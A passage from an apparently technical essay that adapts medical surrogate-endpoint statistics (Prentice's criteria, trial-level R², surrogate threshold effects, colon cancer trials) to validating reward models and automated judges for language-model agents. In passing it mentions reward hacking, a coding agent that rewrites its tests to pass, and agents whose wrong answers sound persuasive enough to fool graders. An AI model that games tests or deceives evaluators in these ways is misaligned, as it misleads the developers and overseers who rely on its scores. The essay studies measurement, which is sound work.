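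Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, give a short proof that this works for yes-or-no outcomes. The chance of the outcome under a treatment is an average over the surrogate's possible values s:

P(Y = 1 | Z) = Σₛ P(Y = 1 | S = s, Z) × P(S = s | Z).

The main condition removes the treatment, Z, from the first factor. If the treatment does not change the surrogate, Z drops out of the second factor too, so the right-hand side does not depend on the treatment. A treatment that changes the outcome must therefore also change the surrogate.

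Some made-up numbers for the customer-support agent illustrate the condition. An automated judge passes or fails each reply. Suppose 90 percent of the passed replies and 20 percent of the failed ones solve the customer's problem for good, whichever model wrote them. If a new model raises the pass rate from 60 to 70 percent, the share of problems solved rises from 62 to 69 percent. But if only 75 percent of the new model's passed replies solve the problem, the pass rate rises by the same ten points while the share solved falls to 58.5 percent. At 80 percent, the share solved would stay at 62 percent, so the pass rate would still show the right direction of change after a modest violation of the condition.

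The reverse inference, from a change in the surrogate to a change in the outcome, also requires assuming that the surrogate's changes do not have canceling effects on risk. In *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, Buyse and Molenberghs (1998) construct an example with 500 patients in each group and a surrogate with three values, which carry risks of 20, 50 and 80 percent. The treatment moves 200 patients out of the middle category, half to the low-risk category and half to the high-risk one. Any test would detect this large change in the surrogate, yet each group has exactly 280 events. Prentice has to rule out such cancellations by assumption, but they cannot happen when the surrogate has only two values.

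### What the condition rules out

The main condition fails whenever a treatment affects the outcome in a way that the surrogate does not measure. Prentice discusses tumour shrinkage as a surrogate for survival in cancer trials, which would qualify only if the treatments did not differ in their life-threatening side effects or in their effects on cancer elsewhere in the body. The fatal infections in BELLINI violated the condition in this way.

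Even without side effects, the condition can be hard to meet. Prentice considers the diagnosis of advanced breast cancer as a surrogate for death from breast cancer in screening trials. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women without the diagnosis have almost no risk of dying from the disease, but narrow enough that, once diagnosed, screened and unscreened women have the same risk as each other.

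A measure can also satisfy the condition for one set of treatments and violate it for another. Blood pressure might work for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but Prentice thought it unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol. Smoking records might work for comparing educational campaigns against lung cancer, but obviously not for comparing drugs meant to prevent it. Support for a surrogate might extend to closely related treatments, such as other schedules of the same kind of screening. But Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about the idea of using surrogates, and cited a large trial in which the intervention improved blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol but did not produce the expected difference in deaths from heart disease.

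### Why one passed test proves little

Researchers usually check the main condition by estimating the treatment's effect on the outcome before and after adjusting for the surrogate. If the adjusted effect differs significantly from zero, the surrogate doesn't capture all of the treatment's effect and fails the test; otherwise it passes. But a small trial may fail to detect a real effect, so the less data researchers have, the more easily a surrogate passes.

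Freedman and colleagues ran the check on a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 middle-aged men with high cholesterol. Over an average of 7.4 years, 6.9 percent of the men on the drug and 8.8 percent of those on placebo had a heart attack or died of coronary disease. The drug's effect on the log-odds scale was −0.261. After adjustment for cholesterol at one year, it was −0.131, with a standard error of 0.134. The remaining effect could easily be chance, so cholesterol passed the check, even though the best estimate left half of the drug's benefit unexplained. Freedman and colleagues call this weak validation because the data merely fail to contradict the condition.

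A sound surrogate can also fail this test. A person's cholesterol varies over time, so adjusting for a single reading accounts for it only partly. Some of the drug's effect would therefore remain after adjustment even if the drug worked only through cholesterol.

Buyse and Molenberghs give a clearer example of a surrogate that passes only because there is too little data. In a trial with 190 patients with macular degeneration, they used the loss of two lines on an eye chart at six months as a surrogate for the loss of three lines at one year. Agreement between the two was excellent, and patients with the early loss had about 19 times the odds of the later one. The treatment, interferon, turned out to be harmful, but the surrogate passed because the treatment's effect on the later loss was no longer significant after adjustment for the early loss. Buyse and Molenberghs calculate that with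 ten times as many patients in the same proportions, the surrogate would have failed, because the data would have shown that the early loss accounts for at most about three quarters of the effect.

### The proportion of the effect explained

Freedman and colleagues proposed to estimate how much of the effect the surrogate accounts for, instead of only testing whether any effect remains. If the treatment effect is 0.50 before adjustment and 0.10 after it, the *proportion explained* is

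1 − 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.80,

or 80 percent. A surrogate that met Prentice's main condition would score 100 percent. Researchers can then require strong evidence of a high proportion, for example that the lower end of the confidence interval lies above 50 or 75 percent.

Few trials could meet that requirement. For cholestyramine the estimate was 50 percent, with a confidence interval from 7 to 591 percent. In the eye trial it was 45 percent, with an interval from −30 to 435 percent. The intervals are wide because the formula divides by the treatment's effect on the true outcome, which most trials measure imprecisely. Freedman and colleagues considered a surrogate that explains the whole treatment effect. If that effect is twice its standard error, which is roughly the threshold for statistical significance, a trial has at best a 39 percent chance of establishing that the surrogate explains at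 least half of it. At four standard errors the chance rises to 92 percent, but the chance of establishing that the surrogate explains at least three quarters is only 25 percent. Buyse and Molenberghs add that researchers who could measure the effect on the true outcome that precisely would have little need for a surrogate.

The measure also has problems that more data would not solve, because it is not a true proportion. Suppose a drug does 0.50 of good through the surrogate and 0.40 of harm through a side effect. The total effect is 0.10, the effect after adjustment is −0.40, and the proportion explained is 1 + 0.40/0.10, or 500 percent. If the harm rose to 0.50, the total effect would be zero. *Assessing surrogate heterogeneity in real world data using meta-learners* notes that the proportion is then undefined. If the harm rose further, the proportion would be negative. The proportion also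 depends on the scale used to measure the effect. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, the same surrogate explains 50 percent of an effect on the log-odds scale but 73 percent of the excess odds.

For measures that follow a bell curve, Buyse and Molenberghs show that the proportion explained mixes the correlation between surrogate and outcome among patients on the same treatment with the size of the treatment's effect on the outcome relative to its effect on the surrogate. When they reanalysed the eye trial using the number of letters patients could read, the correlation was 0.75 (interval 0.69 to 0.82) and the proportion explained was 65 percent (interval −22 to 151). The trial data therefore gave a precise estimate of how well the surrogate tracked the outcome in individual patients, but almost no information about how much of the treatment's effect the surrogate captured.

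Methods that rely on a single trial have since lost favour. *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* (Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) treats it as established that validation needs several trials. Manyara and colleagues call Prentice's criteria "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice". *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* reports that candidate surrogates usually do well on individual patients but less often on comparisons across trials.

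### The condition for a reward proxy

For a reward proxy, the main condition is that, given the score, the true outcome does not depend on which policy wrote the output:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, π₁) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, π₀) for every score s.

If this held, it would solve the problem of transfer. Developers could use outputs from the tested policy π₀ to fit a curve g(s), the chance that an output with score s is good. The average of g(s) over outputs from the stronger policy π₁ would then equal the true share of good outputs under π₁.

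They would have to convert each score into the chance that the reply solves the problem before averaging. Suppose that replies scoring 2, 6 and 10 solve the problem 10, 80 and 90 percent of the time, whoever writes them. The old model always scores 6, while the new one scores 10 on 70 percent of tickets and 2 on the rest. The average score rises from 6 to 7.6, but the share of problems solved falls from 80 to 66 percent. The condition holds perfectly here, but the raw average misleads because going from 2 to 6 raises the chance of solving the problem by 70 percentage points, while going from 6 to 10 raises it by only 10.

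Real policies can easily violate the condition. A perfect test score is weaker evidence of good code when the coding agent has rewritten the tests. Landesberg and Narayan measured a violation when their calibration curve overstated the quality of a deliberately unhelpful policy.

The condition can also fail without any cheating if the two policies earn their high scores on different tasks. Suppose replies scoring 9 solve 95 percent of password problems but only 60 percent of invoice disputes. If nine in ten of the old model's 9s are for passwords, then 91.5 percent of its replies scoring 9 solve the problem. A more capable model might earn half of its 9s on invoices, and the share would then fall to 77.5 percent. Developers can correct for this by fitting a separate curve for each kind of ticket. Prentice likewise allowed the surrogate to consist of several measurements, such as whether a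 cancer has returned and where. This approach corrects only for differences that developers have thought to record.

A direct test of the condition needs scores and true outcomes for individual outputs from both policies. In many products, no case has both, because, as Schultzberg points out, the judge usually scores replies to a fixed set of test questions, while the true outcome comes from live customers. Where people can grade outputs directly, developers could at least check whether the curve's errors average zero under the new policy, which is a weaker but easier test.

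### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

Developers rarely test a reward model for anything like Prentice's main condition. They usually report its *accuracy*, the share of answer pairs in a held-out test set for which it gives the higher score to the answer that a human or another trusted judge prefers. High accuracy is evidence that the score predicts the outcome, which is the easier of the two conditions above. It is not evidence that a given score means the same thing under a new policy, because a fixed test set contains none of that policy's outputs.

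In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the policy optimised against it. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, reversing a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true outcome and the other nine as proxies. For every pair, they optimised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against the proxy and compared the gain in the true outcome with the gain from optimising for that outcome directly. The rank correlation between accuracy and this result was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Reward models of similar accuracy often produced policies of quite different quality.

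The correlation also depended on which comparisons went into the test and on their subject. For PPO, comparing a very good answer with a middling one was most informative, probably because training pushes the policy towards outputs near the top. For best-of-n, it was most informative to compare a middling answer with a poor one. With PPO, the correlation between accuracy and results on the same subject was 0.53 for coding but only 0.15 for mathematics.

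These results may overstate the value of accuracy. Randomly flipping labels makes a reward model worse more or less everywhere, whereas real reward models have systematic faults, such as a bias toward longer responses, that a policy can learn to exploit. Every run also started from the same model, so Wen and colleagues did not test whether a reward model that works well for one policy works well for another.

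Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* For training to work, the reward model has to give noticeably different scores to the outputs the policy produces. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give all of them nearly the same score, and then the policy barely improves. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given gain grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the average variance of the scores across the starting policy's outputs. Cutting the variance a thousandfold therefore raises this minimum time tenfold.

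Since V depends on the policy as well as the reward model, no reward model is best for every policy. Razin and colleagues prove this with two reward models, each of which gives a high score to a different good answer and the same low score to everything else. A policy that sometimes produces the first answer but almost never the second learns quickly from the first reward model and learns almost nothing from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that sometimes produces the second answer but almost never the first. The proof applies to simplified policies with a separate parameter for every possible output, but experiments support its conclusion. They trained several small Pythia and Llama 3.2 models with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65 to 91. The reward model that produced the largest true gain, as judged by another, high-quality reward model, differed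 from one starting policy to the next.

In a further experiment they trained their own reward models for a single Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. One reward model learned only from answers in a public dataset. It was right on 76 percent of pairs from that dataset but only 59 percent of pairs written by the Pythia model. Another learned only from the Pythia model's own answers, and was right on 63 percent of the dataset pairs and 66 percent of the Pythia model's pairs. Reward models that did well on the dataset but badly on the Pythia model's outputs worked poorly for training it and tended to cause *reward hacking*, in which the score rises while the true outcome stalls or falls.

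Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent advantage in testing reward models on outputs from the policy under training, probably because random label errors lower accuracy on every kind of output and so show up on any test set. Razin and colleagues' reward models differed in which outputs they had learned from, and that difference would not show up in a test on the wrong outputs.

Slow learning wastes computing time, but it doesn't mean the proxy is wrong about which outputs are better. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-n sampling, which only ranks outputs. This fits the correlations that Wen and colleagues found. It also fits more recent evidence from *RewardBench 2* and *R-Align*, where benchmark accuracy predicted best-of-n results well but did not predict a policy's collapse in training. Accuracy is therefore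 more useful to a developer who will select among outputs of a known policy than to one who will train a new policy. None of these experiments involved a large step up in capability.

### Judges whose accuracy differs between systems

When a developer compares two systems, an automated judge does little harm by making mistakes if it makes them equally often on both. Schultzberg works this out with two error rates. *Sensitivity* is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and *specificity* is the share of bad outputs that it fails. If a system's true pass rate is p, the judge reports

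sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

If the proxy has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 on both systems, the measured difference between them is the true difference multiplied by 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85. A real gain of 2.0 points then shows up as 1.7, which is in the right direction, and dividing by 0.85 recovers the true size.

Equal error rates are not the same as Prentice's main condition, and the difference matters when capability increases a lot. Suppose that the old system is right half the time, the new one is right 90 percent of the time, and the judge's error rates stay the same. Of the outputs that the judge fails, about 10 percent of the old system's are actually good, against 49 percent of the new system's, because the new system produces so few bad ones. A developer who applied the old system's calibration curve would therefore estimate that the new system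 is right 79 percent of the time instead of 90. Working backwards from the judge's error rates would give the right answer. To choose between these corrections, developers need to know whether the error rates or the calibration curve has stayed fixed, which they cannot determine from the scores alone.

Unequal error rates can do more than change the size of a difference. Suppose that the true pass rate rises from 63 to 65 percent, but the judge is slightly worse at recognising good work from the new system, perhaps because its style is unfamiliar. Sensitivity is 0.90 on the old system's outputs and 0.87 on the new system's, while specificity is 0.95 on both. The judge reports

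- 0.90 × 0.63 + 0.05 × 0.37 = 58.55 percent for the old system, and
- 0.87 × 0.65 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 58.30 percent for the new one.

A real gain of 2.0 points has become a measured loss of 0.25.

Measuring a judge's agreement with human verdicts, the usual check, would barely reveal the problem. In this example, the judge agrees with the true verdict on 91.9 percent of the old system's outputs and 89.8 percent of the new system's. Either figure would look respectable, but the two-point difference is enough to make the judge rank the old system above the new one, because the real improvement is also only two points.

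More test questions do not help. Schultzberg considers a similar case with a real gain of 1.6 points. The judge gets the direction wrong 58 percent of the time with 1,000 questions per system, and would get it wrong every time with unlimited questions, because adding questions only makes the estimate of the distorted difference more precise.

The error can also favour the new system, which is the greater safety risk. Suppose both systems are right 65 percent of the time, but the new one's wrong answers are more persuasive. If the judge's specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.90 for the new system, Schultzberg's formula gives a measured gain of 1.75 points when there is no real gain. One documented cause is that language models tend to prefer their own text, so a judge may be lenient towards a system built on the same model.

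Developers can correct for unequal error rates if people label a sample of outputs from both systems. A rough bound on the difference in error rates is much less useful. In the example with the measured loss of 0.25, a developer who knew only that sensitivity and specificity each differed by at most three points could conclude only that the true change lay between −3.8 and +3.2 points. The labelled samples must also be large. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.87 requires about 1,800 good outputs from each system, so people must label about 2,800 outputs from each. Schultzberg also warns that changing the model may shift the judge's accuracy where changing the prompt does not.

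## Whether effects on the proxy predict effects on the outcome

Human labels can correct a judge's errors in one comparison between two systems, but the next comparison needs new labels. A record of past interventions could be reused if it showed how effects on the proxy relate to effects on the true outcome. Medical statisticians have estimated such relations since the 1990s by combining randomised trials that measured both the proxy and the true outcome.

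A single trial cannot establish whether effects on a proxy predict effects on the outcome. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) shows that for almost any measure a treatment affects, the treatment's average effect on some multiple of that measure exactly equals its average effect on the true outcome. Suppose a drug lowers cholesterol by 10 units, raises the heart rate by 4 beats a minute and prevents 2 heart attacks per hundred patients. One fifth of the fall in cholesterol equals the number of heart attacks prevented per hundred patients, but so does half of the rise in heart rate. Only trials of other drugs can show whether either multiple also predicts those drugs' effects on heart attacks.

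### Estimating the relation across trials

*Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) lists a Bayesian model by Daniels and Hughes (1997) and a joint model by Buyse, Molenberghs and others (2000) among the early methods for combining trials.

1. For each trial, estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, a, and its effect on the true outcome, b, with a standard error for each.
2. Assume that the true effects vary from trial to trial according to a joint distribution, usually a two-dimensional bell curve. It has a variance for each effect and a covariance between them.
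3. Remove the sampling noise. Each trial has a limited number of patients, so the estimated effects vary more than the true effects do. Subtracting the average squared standard error from each observed variance corrects for this.
4. Calculate the *trial-level R²*, which is

R² = Cov(a, b)² / [Var(a) × Var(b)].

R² is the share of variation in the outcome effects that a straight line based on the surrogate effects accounts for. It is 1 if the line predicts every outcome effect perfectly and 0 if there is no linear relation.

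Schultzberg applies the same method to changes in a language-model product, and the customer-support agent shows how much the third step can matter. Suppose that the true effects of past changes on the judge's score have a variance of 4, and that each measured effect has a standard error of 1 point. The observed variance is then 4 + 1 = 5, of which 80 percent is real. Suppose also that the true effects on the share of tickets resolved have a variance of 0.09 and that the standard error is 0.3 points. The observed variance is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, of which only half is real. If the true R² is 0.6, an analyst who ignores the noise will get

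0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

A developer who relied on that figure could wrongly discard a useful proxy. Subtracting the noise recovers 0.6 on average in a very large record, but the correction is imprecise. In Schultzberg's simulations with 200 past changes, a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal, the corrected estimate was typically off by about 0.17.

The correction also assumes that the errors in the two effects are unrelated. They would be related if a company judged the same customer sessions that it used to measure the outcome, since an unusually easy batch of tickets would raise both. In Schultzberg's simulations, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors raised the average estimate from about 0.6 to 0.86, and a correlation of 0.5 raised it to 0.98. Noise can therefore make a proxy look much worse or much better than it is. Sofeu and Rondeau (2020), in *How to use frailtypack for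 validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, report that in medical analyses of survival data, the standard noise adjustment often fails to produce an estimate.

### Why evidence from within trials cannot take its place

Saad and Buyse (2020) note in *Statistical Considerations for Trials in Adjuvant Treatment of Colorectal Cancer* that researchers can check the association between a surrogate and the outcome in any series of patients, even without randomisation. Schultzberg uses two constructed examples to prove that such evidence does not settle how treatment effects on the two are related.

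In one example, each change to a system raises the average proxy score by 1 or 2 points and raises or lowers the average outcome by 1 point. One coin toss decides the size of the first effect, and an independent toss decides the direction of the second. For each change, a customer's outcome is the proxy score multiplied by a slope, plus random noise. If a change raises the score by 2 and lowers the outcome by 1, the slope is −½. Every change affects the outcome only through the score, so Prentice's main condition holds exactly. But a developer who sees the score rise by 2 points cannot tell whether the outcome got better or worse, because the slope differs from one change to the next.

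This example is extreme because a higher score goes with a worse outcome in half the changes. A developer with data on individual customers would notice that, but still wouldn't know which slope the next change would have. Slopes that vary without changing sign would also weaken the prediction.

In the other example, every change shifts the proxy and the outcome by the same amount, so the effect on one perfectly predicts the effect on the other. But individual scores and outcomes also contain a lot of random noise, and the noise in one is unrelated to the noise in the other. A customer's score is therefore only a rough guide to the outcome, and knowing which version of the system replied improves the prediction. This means Prentice's condition fails in every trial, even though the proxy is ideal for deciding which changes to release.

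### How large an effect on the proxy is enough?

Sofeu and Rondeau describe two objections that Gail and others raised to relying on R². First, nobody can say in general what value below 1, such as 0.8, is high enough to make a surrogate valid. Second, unless R² is exactly 1, the predicted effect of a new treatment on the outcome stays uncertain however many patients the new trial enrols, whereas measuring the outcome directly gives a more precise estimate as more patients enrol.

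In 2006, Burzykowski and Buyse proposed the *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a nonzero effect on the true outcome. To find it, they fit a line relating effects on the surrogate to effects on the outcome and draw prediction limits around it, which widen as the relation weakens. The threshold is the point at which the limits no longer include zero benefit. A weak surrogate can still be useful for a drug with a very large effect, unless the threshold is higher than any drug could plausibly reach.

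Agencies use these measures differently. Weir and Taylor name Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) as one that sets numerical cut-offs. In cancer, IQWiG treats a surrogate as valid if the confidence interval for the trial-level correlation lies entirely at or above 0.85 (an R² of about 0.72), and as invalid if the interval lies entirely at or below 0.7 (an R² of 0.49). Between those limits, the surrogate threshold effect can still support a conclusion. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) instead asks companies to quantify the relation and carry its uncertainty into their estimates of benefit, and does not accept association among individual patients as sufficient. The support agent's true R² of 0.6 is a correlation of 0.77, so the judge would fall between IQWiG's two limits even if the relation were known exactly.

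### Disease-free survival in colon cancer

In colon cancer, *disease-free survival*, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, is one of the best-tested surrogates in medicine. After surgeons remove the tumour, many patients have chemotherapy to kill any remaining cancer cells. Trials of this chemotherapy traditionally measured overall survival after five years, but disease-free survival gives an answer sooner.

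Burzykowski, Buyse and colleagues (2008), in *Exploring and validating surrogate endpoints in colorectal cancer*, used data on 20,898 patients from 18 trials, which provided 25 comparisons between treatments. They measured disease-free survival over three years and overall survival over five. The correlation between the treatment effects was 0.92, with a confidence interval from 0.90 to 0.95, which clears IQWiG's higher limit. The fitted line was

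log(hazard ratio for death) = 0.03 + 0.90 × log(hazard ratio for recurrence or death).

The surrogate threshold effect was a hazard ratio of 0.81, meaning that a new treatment had to reduce the rate of recurrence or death by at least 19 percent before analysts could predict any survival benefit. If they had followed disease-free survival for only one year, the required reduction would have been 39 percent. Disease-free survival worked as a surrogate because recurrence was usually soon fatal. Half of the patients whose cancer returned died within 12 months, and 91 percent of those with a recurrence in the first three years died before the end of the fifth year.

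Burzykowski and colleagues then tested the line on eight comparisons from Japanese trials with 5,233 patients, none of which had been used to fit it. The observed effect on survival fell within the prediction limits every time, even though some of the patients had rectal cancer instead of colon cancer. This is the right kind of test, but it was lenient because the limits could be wide. In one comparison, the hazard ratio for recurrence or death was 0.69, well past the threshold. The predicted hazard ratio for death was 0.73, but the standard error implies an interval from about 0.50 to 1.08. The observed value was 0.91. The interval included both a halving of the death rate and a small increase, mainly because the trial was small and gave only a rough estimate of the effect on recurrence or death. The surrogate threshold effect leaves out that source of error, so a small trial has to show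 an effect larger than the threshold to predict a survival benefit. The Japanese drugs also work in much the same way as fluorouracil, the standard drug in the original trials, so the test provided little evidence about drugs with new mechanisms.

Later treatments changed how well the same surrogate, disease-free survival, predicted overall survival. As doctors got better at treating cancers that had returned, survival after recurrence rose from about one year to about two, so preventing a recurrence had less effect on who was alive at five years. *Association between disease-free survival and overall survival when survival is prolonged* (2010) simulated this by doubling the time from recurrence to death in the original data. The R² was only 0.51 for five-year survival, but 0.67 for six-year survival and 0.70 for seven-year survival, because longer follow-up included more of the delayed deaths.

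Data from newer trials were mixed. Sargent, Shi and colleagues (2011) analysed six trials with 12,676 patients in *Two or three year disease-free survival (DFS) as a primary end-point*, including trials of the newer drugs oxaliplatin and irinotecan. Across all patients, the model-based R² was between 0.17 and 0.49, while a simpler calculation on the same trials gave 0.58 to 0.76. In patients with stage III cancer, which has spread to nearby lymph nodes, the model-based figure was at least 0.79. The two methods may have disagreed so much because six trials are very few for estimating a correlation.

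Later evidence for the surrogate was stronger than the simulation had suggested, at least in stage III. Yin, Salem and colleagues (2022), in *Reevaluating disease-free survival as an endpoint vs overall survival in stage III*, studied nine trials with 18,396 patients and found an R² of 0.82 or 0.92 for five-year survival, depending on the method. The relation strengthened with longer follow-up. *A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* (2026), which reviewed 39 evaluations of surrogates in colorectal cancer, reports a median R² of 0.92 for disease-free survival, but only 0.55 for progression-free survival and 0.33 for tumour shrinkage in cancer that has spread to other organs. The review also recommends reassessing surrogates for immunotherapy.

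Melanoma suggests why. Ipilimumab, given after surgery to prevent a relapse, lengthened survival compared with placebo when doctors lacked today's best treatments for relapse. *New Perspectives and Open Issues in the Adjuvant and Neoadjuvant Treatment* reports that newer drugs also clearly delay relapse, but that no trial has shown that giving them after surgery lengthens survival. Some patients in the comparison groups may do just as well by taking the same drugs after a relapse.

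The relation between a reward proxy and the true outcome can change in the same way. Suppose a company starts having staff check every support reply that a customer marks as unhelpful. Fewer of the agent's failures would then leave customers with unsolved problems. The same improvement in the judge's score would therefore prevent fewer lasting problems than before, even though neither the judge nor the agent had changed.

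### A rule for releasing changes to language models

Schultzberg uses the relation between effects to decide whether a company should release a change, reject it or test it on live customers. The calculation requires the two effects to follow a joint bell curve. In the support example, the average past change raised the judge's score by 0.5 points and the share of tickets resolved by 0.05 points. With the variances given above, a new change that raises the measured score by x points has a predicted effect on resolution of

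0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5) points,

and the true effect varies around this prediction with a standard deviation of 0.22 points. At x = 2.94, the predicted gain is 0.28 points, which leaves a 10 percent chance that the change does no good or does harm. If the company accepts that level of risk, it releases any change that raises the score by at least 2.94 points. It rejects changes that lower the score by 3.02 points or more, because they have at most a 10 percent chance of being improvements. Everything in between goes to a live experiment.

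Under this rule the company would release 14 percent of changes and reject 6 percent without a live experiment, but the remaining 80 percent would still need one. The 2.94-point threshold is a surrogate threshold effect for the support agent. It rises to 4.84 points if the R² is 0.3 and falls to 1.85 points if the R² is 0.9. The threshold also depends on how precisely the developer measures the new change. If the standard error of the score is 2 points instead of 1, the threshold is 5.18 points, and adding more past changes to the record does not lower it.

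These thresholds assume that the company knows the relation exactly. In simulations with a risk limit of 5 percent, Schultzberg estimated the relation from records of different sizes. On average, about 3 percent of the released changes did no good or did harm. But some records gave a misleading relation, and that share exceeded 5 percent for a fifth of the records with 100 past changes and for 6 percent of those with 400. In the worst case it was nearly 17 percent.

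For a test on real data, Schultzberg used an archive of experiments by Upworthy, a website that showed readers different headlines for the same article and counted their clicks. Excluding tests with faulty randomisation and headlines that too few people had seen left 183 independent comparisons. GPT-4o-mini scored each headline from 0 to 100 on how clearly it told readers what they would get, and the true outcome was the share of readers who clicked. The corrected R² was 0.023. Noise alone would have reduced the apparent R² by only about a third, so it does not explain the weak relation.

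The resulting threshold for release was 134 points, more than the largest possible difference on a 100-point scale. Every headline would therefore have gone to a live test, which is appropriate when a proxy predicts almost nothing. This is weak evidence that AI judges are poor proxies in general, because Schultzberg asked the judge about clarity, and a vague headline can attract clicks by making readers curious. A judge asked to predict clicks might have done better.

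### Which changes belong together?

The rule depends on the next change being a draw from the same intervention class as the changes in the record. Pooling changes from different classes can create a relation that exists in none of them. Schultzberg gives an example with two equally common classes. In one class, the average effect on both the proxy and the outcome is −3. In the other, both averages are +3. Within each class, each effect has a variance of 1 and the two effects are unrelated, so the R² is zero. When an analyst pools the classes, the distance between their averages adds 9 to each variance and 9 to the covariance, which gives

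R² = 9² / (10 × 10) = 0.81.

The pooled relation separates the two classes but doesn't help choose between members of the same class.

Researchers can make this mistake with AI benchmarks. Suppose they compare a benchmark with human ratings across small models from several years ago and today's large models. The large models do better on both, so the correlation is high. Schultzberg calls this an extreme case of pooling, because a developer may then use the benchmark to choose between two minor revisions of one model. The benchmark could rank the generations correctly and still be useless for that choice.

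Pooling can also make the rule unsafe. In another simulation, Schultzberg combined a class resembling prompt revisions, with an R² of 0.72, and a class resembling model replacements, with an R² of 0.02. The pooled R² was 0.27. The pooled rule released about a tenth of the model replacements, and 10.6 percent of those releases did no good or did harm, although the risk limit was 5 percent. A rule based on model replacements alone would have required a 13.5-point rise in the score for release and sent all of them to live experiments.

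Developers can guard against this by defining the classes before they look at the results and fitting a separate line to each. If the slopes differ by more than chance would explain, the classes should not be pooled. Developers can also set some past changes aside and check whether the fitted line predicts their effects. But both checks detect only differences that the developer has recorded. Schultzberg simulated a record in which one change in five belonged to an unrecognised group with a weaker relation between the two effects. The estimated R² was 0.34, close to the true value of 0.33, yet 26 percent of the changes that the rule released were mistakes, above the limit of 10 percent. The rule failed even though the next change came from the same mixed population as the record, because the bell curve described that population poorly.

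### Does a more capable policy belong with its predecessors?

If past and future changes are independent draws from one class, their order carries no information. That is hard to believe when capability is increasing. Suppose that in each of the support agent's first five upgrades, a 10-point gain in judge score came with a 2-point gain in resolution, but in each of the next five it came with only a 1-point gain. The average gain in resolution is 1.5 points, but because the gains have declined, a sensible forecast for the eleventh upgrade would be 1 point or lower.

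A large upgrade can also fall outside the range of the record. With Schultzberg's numbers, a new model that raised the judge's score by 10 points would be more than four standard deviations above the average past change, and a record of 200 changes would almost certainly contain nothing like it. The formula still predicts a gain of 0.93 points in resolution and puts the chance of no benefit below 1 in 100,000. It gives its most confident predictions for the upgrades on which the record has the least evidence, because that confidence comes entirely from extending a straight line beyond the data. Schultzberg acknowledges that the line would bend if quality had a ceiling, or if users could not perceive small improvements.

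Medicine has a similar problem with each new drug. Stuart Baker, a statistician at the US National Cancer Institute, proposed five criteria for using a surrogate from earlier trials to judge a new treatment. Two concern the statistical precision of the prediction. The other three are that the new treatment works by a similar biological mechanism, that patients receive similar treatment after the surrogate endpoint, and that harmful side effects are unlikely to appear after that point. The Japanese colon cancer drugs met the mechanism criterion, but venetoclax in BELLINI did not. Better treatment for recurrent colon cancer violated the criterion about later treatment.

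All three criteria have counterparts for AI policies:

- **Mechanism.** A new support agent may score higher because it solves more problems, as its predecessors did, or because its wrong answers sound more authoritative. People can read a sample of replies to find out, but a persuasive wrong answer may deceive them too.
- **What happens afterwards.** Staff may check an agent's work less often once it has a good reputation. Mistakes that they used to catch would then reach customers, so the same score would go with worse outcomes.
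- **Late harm.** Code can pass every test today and contain a security flaw that causes damage months later. This matters more as agents take on larger projects, because more of the consequences come after the scoring.

A large increase in capability can put all three criteria in doubt at once. The record alone then cannot support the old relation, though the relation may still hold.

Another method avoids the need for a record of similar interventions. Athey and colleagues' *surrogate index*, which Margueritte and colleagues set out formally, predicts the long-term outcome from several short-term measures. For the support agent, let X be what the company knows before the agent replies, such as the type of ticket and the customer's history. Let S be a set of early measures, such as the judge's score and whether the customer wrote back within an hour, and let Y be whether the problem stays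 solved for seven days. The company uses old records to estimate

h(x, s) = E[Y | X = x, S = s],

the average outcome for tickets with those characteristics and early measures. It then runs a short experiment with the old and new policies, calculates h for every ticket, and takes the difference between the two averages as the estimated effect on Y.

This method extends the calibration curve from individual outputs to several measures and adds information about each case. It doesn't need earlier policy changes, but it makes two strong assumptions instead. The first is that Prentice's condition holds among tickets with the same X, so once the company knows the early measures, knowing which policy replied doesn't help predict the outcome. The second is *comparability*, meaning the relation between the outcome and (X, S) is the same in the old records and the new experiment. Together, these assumptions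 require h to be correct for the new policy as well as the old one.

Adding more early measures makes Prentice's condition more plausible. A persuasive wrong answer might get a high score from the judge, but the customer's second message an hour later could reveal the mistake. Randomising customers between the two policies does not make h reliable, however. Margueritte and colleagues point out that it removes bias from the comparison between policies but not from the relation between S and Y. If customers with simple problems tend to get high scores and have no further trouble, the score will look more useful than it is unless X records how simple each problem was.

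The surrogate index can therefore help with a policy unlike its predecessors, but only if its early measures capture whatever is different about that policy. With a long record of interventions, researchers need to know less about how the policy affects the outcome. Weir and Taylor report that cancer researchers mostly rely on how effects on the surrogate and effects on the outcome relate across trials, while methods that trace the effect through the surrogate have gained more acceptance in vaccine development. Developers of frontier models often have neither a long record of comparable upgrades nor a full list of what to measure.

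### Assembling a record of past policies

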